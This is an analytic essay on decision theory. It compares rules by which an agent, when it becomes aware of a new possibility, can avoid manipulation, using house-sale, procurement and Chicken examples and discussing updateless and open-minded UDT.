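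Suppose the buyer has 90 percent confidence in a prior that makes costs of 2 and 4 equally likely, and 10 percent in one that makes 2 twice as likely as 4. She acts on the first because she trusts it more. Then she learns that a cost of 6 is possible. She can extend the first prior to include 6 in many ways, all of which keep 2 and 4 equally likely but differ on how likely 6 is. If she divides her 90 percent equally among ten of these versions, each gets 9 percent. If she considers only one version of the second prior, that version keeps the full 10 percent. She now trusts it more than any other single prior, so she acts on it.

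The same thing can happen even if she starts out 99 percent confident in her favorite, provided that she splits it into enough versions.

This could stop a cost-2 supplier from speaking up. Once the buyer thinks a cost of 2 is twice as likely as a cost of 4, she buys only 12 units from a cost-4 supplier, so the rent a cost-2 supplier gets from that contract falls from 28 to 24. He gains only if she also buys more than 2 units from cost-6 suppliers, and for that she must think a cost of 6 has a probability above 1/7. If her beliefs are log-concave, the probability can't be that high, so at best he would break even.

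Schipper thinks reverse Bayesianism suits ordinary discoveries better than what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which can change how a person sees everything else. He still expects the rule to become more useful, because it lets economists compare the contracts a buyer would offer before and after a discovery, as in the procurement model. In an earlier experiment, Ma and Schipper tested one of the rule's main assumptions, that becoming aware of something doesn't change people's attitudes to risk. They could not reject the assumption, but they had only made participants aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries, so the result may not hold for transformative experiences.

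In the procurement example, the buyer's change of prior is hard to defend. She still has 90 percent confidence in priors that make costs of 2 and 4 equally likely, and she abandons them only because she has split that confidence ten ways. A counterpart could cause this by suggesting more and more ways the new cost might fit her favorite prior. The split would make no difference if she averaged her priors instead of picking one. She would give a cost of 2 a probability of about 52 percent before hearing of the new cost, and afterwards she could keep almost the same balance between 2 and 4 however many versions he suggested.

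## Rules for deciding which discoveries may change a policy

A buyer who never reconsidered her menu would be safe from suppliers who invent costs, but she would lose every supplier whose costs really were high. An agent wants a rule that blocks invented costs and lets true warnings through. Closed-mindedness and UE-OMU are two candidates from the literature, and commenters have proposed a third, randomizing. We add ignoring or discounting what an interested party says, checking it, and looking for rival possibilities.

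We can test the rules on the woman selling her house. Suppose the buyer tells her about oil tanks, and she decides she should have put the chance of having one at 30 percent. That is above 1/4, so by her own estimate she should take his $385,000. The table shows what she ends up with.

| What she does | If there is no tank | If there is a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her old policy | $400,000 | $340,000 |
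| Revises it at once | $385,000 | $385,000 |
| Pays $1,000 for a survey, then decides | $399,000 | $384,000 |

### Ignoring every discovery

A closed-minded seller always keeps her old policy. She ends up $15,000 better off than an open-minded seller if the buyer made up the tank, and $45,000 worse off if the tank is real. Her rule therefore pays on average only if fewer than a quarter of such warnings are true.

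She also can't always follow it, because a discovery may show that her plan is impossible. Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded agent could be open-minded only in those cases, or adopt the possible policy closest to the old one. A counterpart could exploit the first suggestion. The buyer could tell the seller that the city bans sales without a tank certificate, which would make her reconsider everything. The second suggestion requires a measure of closeness. If she can't sell for $400,000 without a certificate, it isn't obvious whether the closest policy is to buy a certificate or to stay in the house.

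### Ignoring what an adversary could exploit

In the seller's case, UE-OMU still lets very few true warnings change the policy, even though it keeps the old policy only when revising it would make the agent exploitable. One type of adversary who would gain from the revision is enough to make her exploitable, however rare that type is. Suppose one buyer in a hundred knows that the house has no tank and mentions tanks anyway. Against him, the seller gets $385,000 by revising and $400,000 by holding out. Under UE-OMU, she therefore holds out, even if the other 99 buyers are honest and most of the houses they warn about have tanks.

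In effect, the rule discards any warning that a liar could profitably have copied, but allows warnings that nobody can fake. For example, if a plumber points to water coming through the ceiling, the rule allows his warning even though he will earn money from the repair, because he can't fake the leak.

EA-OMU already compares the seller's expected loss to adversaries with her expected gain in all other cases. If she softened the rule to block a revision only when the loss is greater, the rule would repeat that comparison.

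### Ignoring or discounting an interested party

The seller might instead ignore any possibility raised by someone who would profit if she took it seriously. This works very well against the mugger who claims magic powers, because he is asking for the money himself. She can ignore his story however many lives he mentions, and she loses almost nothing by doing so because true warnings of that kind are very rare.

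The rule works badly when the people who profit from a discovery are also the best informed about it. Suppliers with a cost of 6 are the best source of information about such costs, and a buyer who ignores them earns about 87 per job instead of 103. In Chicken, Alice can't apply the rule without knowing whom she is facing, because a normal opponent dares in order to frighten her, while a crazy one would dare even if she learned nothing from it. If she ignores every dare, normal opponents stop daring, but she crashes into all the crazy ones.

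A counterpart can also hide his interest. The buyer of the house could ask a friend to mention oil tanks to the seller at a party.

Discounting is gentler than ignoring, and economists have a precise model of it for ordinary evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe an agent who is unsure whether a message comes from the source it appears to come from. If p(ω) is the prior probability of a state ω, her new probability after a message s is proportional to

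[τσ(s | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | ω)] × p(ω).

Here σ is the probability of the message if the source is what it seems, ρ is its probability otherwise, and τ is how much she trusts the source.

In one example, someone receives a text asking for money. A relative would send one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. A scammer always asks. If the recipient is certain the text is genuine, the two senders' requests are equally convincing, because each is twice as likely if the sender is in need. But if the recipient is only 99 percent sure it is genuine, and initially thinks need is as likely as not, the relative's text raises the probability of need to about 66 percent and the acquaintance's raises it to only 50.2 percent, because an acquaintance is so unlikely to ask that a scam is a better explanation.

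People seem not to trust their sources of information completely. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95 percent of participants behaved as though they were less than fully confident in their source.

This model helps the seller less than she might hope, because distrusting the buyer reduces the weight she gives his message but doesn't lower her prior. If she doesn't trust him at all, the formula returns her prior, which is already 30 percent. She can think he is a complete liar and still sell, because he has made her think of a possibility that seems likely even without his word for it.

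She would have to discount the new possibility itself, by multiplying its weight by τ. If she cuts the weight from 30 percent to 15, she holds out. But the buyer can offset the discount by describing a bigger loss. If he says the soil may be contaminated, at a cost of $150,000 instead of $60,000, and she gives this the same 15 percent weight, holding out is worth only $377,500 and she sells. In general, he can cancel a discount of τ by making the loss 1/τ times as large. An honest buyer who knows only about a tank can't do that, so the discount hurts honest buyers more than liars.

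### Checking the claim and looking for rivals

The seller could let anyone suggest a possibility but get its probability from somebody else. With a 30 percent chance of a tank, the best she can do without more information is the $385,000 offer. If a survey can settle the question while the offer is still open, she expects

0.7 × $400,000 + 0.3 × $385,000 = $395,500,

so she should be willing to pay up to $10,500 for one. Even at 10 percent, when she would otherwise hold out, a survey is worth $4,500 to her.

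This keeps her from acting on an invented claim while still letting her act on a true warning, and it costs her little. But a buyer who has made up the tank can make his offer expire that evening, before she can check. Alice has no time to check anything about the driver coming toward her, and the mugger claims his powers come from outside our universe, where nobody can check.

When Alice can't check a discovery, she can at least look for rival possibilities before she revises her policy, which works best when the decision is close. In the game with bluffers, she had heard only of the crazy type and put its probability at 11.8 percent, just above the 10 percent at which she swerves. If she asks who else might dare, she needs to give only 15 percent of her probability to harmless drivers to go back to daring. If she had started by giving the crazy type 50 percent, she would need to give harmless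 drivers 80 percent.

It is also the only one of these rules that can help against silence, because it doesn't depend on anyone else speaking. A seller who hears about oil tanks and asks what might make her house worth more could think of a new railway station. If a supplier tells a buyer only about high costs, she might ask whether some suppliers have unusually low ones. In the earlier example, where the buyer had thought only of a cost of 4, this would cut the profit of a supplier with a cost of 2 from 56 to 48.

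But the search can make things worse. Alice might think of two kinds of reckless driver instead of a harmless one, which would make her more inclined to swerve. The search can also lead an agent to discount a true warning, as the story about poor soil would if there really were a tank under the dead grass.

She also needs to know when to stop searching, because if she continues until she finds a reason to keep her policy, she might as well be closed-minded, and if she stops at the first reason to change it, she is as easy to manipulate as before. She could decide in advance to think of three rivals and act on whatever she then believes, but a counterpart who knows her well could guess which three she would think of.

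### Driving on at random

Under the remaining rule, the agent accepts the discovery but changes its response to it. A commenter on Soto's post suggested that an agent whose opponent has committed to driving straight should sometimes drive straight too, often enough that the opponent wishes he had cooperated. A comment on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes the same idea in bargaining. The agent rejects unfair offers at random, with probabilities chosen so that a more unfair offer gives the other side a lower expected payoff.

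For example, suppose a man proposes how to split $10 with a woman who thinks $5 is fair. If he offers $4, she can accept 80 percent of the time, which leaves him with $4.80 on average. If he offers $2, she can accept 55 percent of the time, which leaves him with $4.40 on average. He therefore does best by offering $5. But if he sincerely believes that $4 is fair and offers that, they still reach a deal 80 percent of the time, which would be much better than the war between Kokotajlo's two AI systems.

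In Chicken, the earlier version of this policy had Alice drive on after 11 percent of dares. In fact, any probability above 1/10 deters a normal predictor whose payoffs mirror hers and who can't foresee the actual draw. If hers is only just above 1/10, she gets about

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9

against a crazy opponent and 0 against a normal one, so the policy is worth −1.9p.

| Probability of a crazy opponent (p) | Always dare | Always swerve after a dare | Drive on just over 1/10 of the time |
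|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 1/5 | −2 | −1 | −0.38 |
| 1/2 | −5 | −1 | −0.95 |
| 2/3 | −6.67 | −1 | −1.27 |

Randomizing beats always daring for any value of p, even one so low that a closed-minded and an open-minded Alice would both have dared. It beats always swerving when p is below 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

It also makes her much less sensitive to p when a crash is very bad. If both players would lose c in a crash, she needs to drive on only slightly more than 1/c of the time. She then loses about 2 − 1/c to a crazy opponent, so randomizing beats swerving whenever

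p < 1/(2 − 1/c).

This threshold never falls below 1/2. If a crash meant a loss of 1,000 and Alice had to choose between always daring and always swerving, she would swerve once p rose above one in a thousand. If she can randomize, an opponent has to convince her that he is more likely than not to be crazy.

All of this fails if the predictor can foresee the draw. He then dares in the nine games out of ten when she will swerve, and her policy is worth −0.9 − p. That is −1.1 at p = 1/5, where she would do better always to swerve, and −0.95 at p = 1/20, where she would do better always to dare. Macé and colleagues assume a predictor who knows exactly how Alice will act, which on a strict reading includes the draw. Another commenter on Soto's post argued that real agents can avoid this, because a quantum source can produce random numbers that even a vastly more capable opponent can't predict.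 He also suggested basing the decision on obscure details of one's past, but that works only if the opponent doesn't know them.

Randomizing also works only if the opponent loses something when she refuses. Suppose the stranger who demands $20,000 from Alice would lose $5,000 by carrying out his threat to sink her boat. She has to refuse more than 80 percent of the time to make the threat unprofitable. A fanatic would then cost her about $84,000 on average, compared with $100,000 if she always refused. Randomizing therefore beats paying only if fewer than about 24 percent of those who would threaten her are fanatics. That is barely better than always refusing, which beats paying if fewer than 20 percent are. A buyer who lies about an oil tank loses nothing if the seller ignores him, so he will keep trying unless she ignores him every time.

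Soto had two objections to the commenter's proposal. First, he asked why an agent would want to drive on after learning that the other driver will too, unless it cared about fairness for its own sake. An updateless Alice can answer that driving on is part of the policy that was best from her prior. Second, he doubted that the other side would respond by cooperating, since it might instead commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differed too much from its own. This is harder to answer, because an opponent who has bound himself to ignore Alice's probabilities counts as crazy. If enough opponents do so, p rises above 0.53 and she should swerve.

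### Can an agent learn everything and then choose what to use?

Soto argues that letting an agent learn everything and then decide which information to act on doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises in that decision. If the agent's way of deciding depends on the information, anyone who controls the information can influence the decision. If it doesn't, the agent has in effect decided in advance and is updateless about that information.

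The rules above illustrate this. A closed-minded seller can't be manipulated by what she hears, because nothing she hears changes her policy. A seller who ignores interested parties has to use information to work out who is interested, so the buyer sends a friend. A seller who looks for rivals depends on what comes to mind.

But the argument doesn't show that every way of depending on information is equally dangerous. The seller who orders a survey depends on the surveyor, but the buyer can't move an oil tank or easily corrupt a surveyor he has never met. Soto thinks no rule works for every possible prior, but he allows that an agent might notice that discoveries of a certain kind are usually safe. He expects practical improvements to be possible and thinks they could conceivably make the problem negligible.

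His own example shows why awareness makes this harder. Suppose an agent wants to stay ignorant of a certain digit of pi because it might be asked to bet on that digit as if it were a coin toss. If the only other use for the digit were answering a quiz show question, the agent could commit to working it out for the quiz and then forgetting it. But an agent usually can't list the situations in which a piece of information will matter, and it certainly can't do so for a possibility it hasn't thought of.

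Soto also does not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem. Becoming more capable makes it easier for a system to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against the copy, because the other side also gets better at finding tricks.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. When it learns something, it responds as its past self would have wanted in that situation. Information could hurt it only if some perverse agent punished it for knowing, and Yudkowsky thought the punisher should lose by doing so. Another commenter similarly argued that, at worst, the agent can do what it would have done if it had remained ignorant.

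Soto agreed that an updateless agent can plan to use information, but worried that it has to choose in advance which information to use and may choose badly. Awareness growth is another problem for Yudkowsky's view. Before the dare, Alice was unaware that crazy opponents existed, so there is no fact about how she would have wanted to respond to them. She has to invent one by reconstructing her prior. If she then decides to swerve, the normal predictor gains 1 by daring, so he isn't behaving perversely. If she instead does what she would have done in ignorance, she drives into every crazy opponent she meets.

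The commenter who defended open-mindedness against Soto would give it up only for specific, known reasons, and the same test could apply to each of these rules. A seller who knows that buyers in her town often invent oil tanks can ignore the next buyer who mentions one and stay open to everything else. She then doesn't have to choose one rule for all situations, but a buyer can still choose a trick she hasn't heard of.

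### Acting on a later prior

Demski starts from the opposite worry, that an updateless agent will stay stuck with a bad prior. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can be almost arbitrary, because the agent hasn't had time to think. They want it to behave as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it.

In their version of counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the player for $10 if a coin lands heads, and may give her $100 if it lands tails, depending on whether he predicts she would pay on heads. The coin may be biased, and she sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what she would do after seeing those particular tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If he instead considers every series of tosses she could have seen, and bases his chance of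 paying her on how often she would pay across all of them, she should ignore the practice tosses and always pay.

The general condition comes from splitting up her expected utility:

E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o),

where φ is her choice in one situation and the sum runs over the situations o she might find herself in. She can treat news in the ordinary way as long as her choice has almost no effect on how likely each situation is or on how well she does in the others.

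This suggests a test for discoveries as well. If the seller's buyers can't tell how she will react to the word "tank", her reaction doesn't affect how often they say it, and she can revise her policy freely. Alice's case is different, because planning to swerve after a dare raises the probability of a dare from p to 1. By this test she should be careful, but it doesn't determine what she should do next.

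*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes a way to keep learning in both kinds of case. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on everything the agent has observed up to time n. Under a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time t follows the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. If f(t) is always 0, the agent is updateless in the standard way and never meets the condition. If f(t) = t, it updates immediately. If f(t) = t/2, in week 100 it acts on what it had learned by week 50.

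An agent with that lag pays the predictor whenever he tosses a new coin, because the latest result hasn't yet entered the prior it acts on. If he keeps coming back about the same old toss, the agent soon stops paying. The agent would also stop obeying the lizards, who reward agents for refusing to pay on Earth, once its evidence that it is on Earth entered that prior.

Demski also considers a stricter condition, under which the agent's choices must eventually agree with all of its priors, including P₀. The original prior must then never conflict with later evidence. Whether a broad prior can meet this condition is an open question.

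Eventual Learning does little for Alice if she always swerves, because then both normal and crazy opponents dare. It could work well if she randomizes. If she drives on 11 percent of the time, normal opponents swerve, so only crazy ones dare. Suppose she starts by treating every possible share of crazy opponents as equally likely. If she then sees one dare in 100 games, her estimate of the chance that the next opponent is crazy falls from 1/2 to 2/102, or about 2 percent.

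She has now given normal opponents a new way to manipulate her. Suppose one of them plays her repeatedly without her recognizing him. Each dare leaves him, on average, only 0.1 worse off than swerving would. If he dares in the next 100 games, she will have seen 101 dares in 200 games, and her estimate will be 102/202, which is just high enough for her to start swerving every time. He will have lost about 10, which he gets back in ten games. A lag in her learning would delay his reward without adding to his losses. She could add to them by driving on a fifth of the time. He would then need 54 dares, each leaving him 1 worse off, but she would lose 2.8 instead of about 2 to each crazy opponent.

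Demski's essay gives Alice no rule for deciding whose influence on her later priors to trust. Its argument for deferring to those priors relies on the reflection principle. For example, if Alice learned that her future self would give crazy opponents a probability of 30 percent, she should adopt 30 percent now. This makes sense if her future self will simply have seen more and thought longer, but much less sense if a normal opponent will have chosen what she sees.

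His main example doesn't raise this problem, because nobody in it is trying to mislead the AI. He imagines an AI whose designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is right. The AI will be able to work it out, so the designers would want it to act on the answer instead of remaining divided between the two.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that an agent can't tell safe updates from unsafe ones in advance, and that someone might punish it for learning which beliefs it endorses. Demski was comfortable assuming that nobody would, at least to get clean theoretical results, as long as the resulting theory also handled the possibility "somewhat sanely". The assumption makes sense for a first theorem, but it excludes some of the agents who matter here, such as the patient opponent in Chicken, who responds to how Alice learns because he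 benefits from doing so.

Demski also argued that an agent can get some of the benefits of both approaches by paying the returning predictor only a limited number of times. The commenter replied that the agent still has to choose one or the other each time. Demski answered that it could split even a single decision by randomizing, though he thought this was a minor point; it matters more to Alice.

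The bargaining between hypotheses in *Geometric UDT* has a weakness that a counterpart could exploit. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product of their gains is then zero under every policy that leaves neither worse off, so the agent has no reason to choose any improvement over ordinary updating. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but he hasn't worked out how to choose one. Until someone does, a counterpart who prefers to face an agent that updates, as a normal opponent in Chicken does, could make the agent update by getting it to think of the exact opposite of something it might value.
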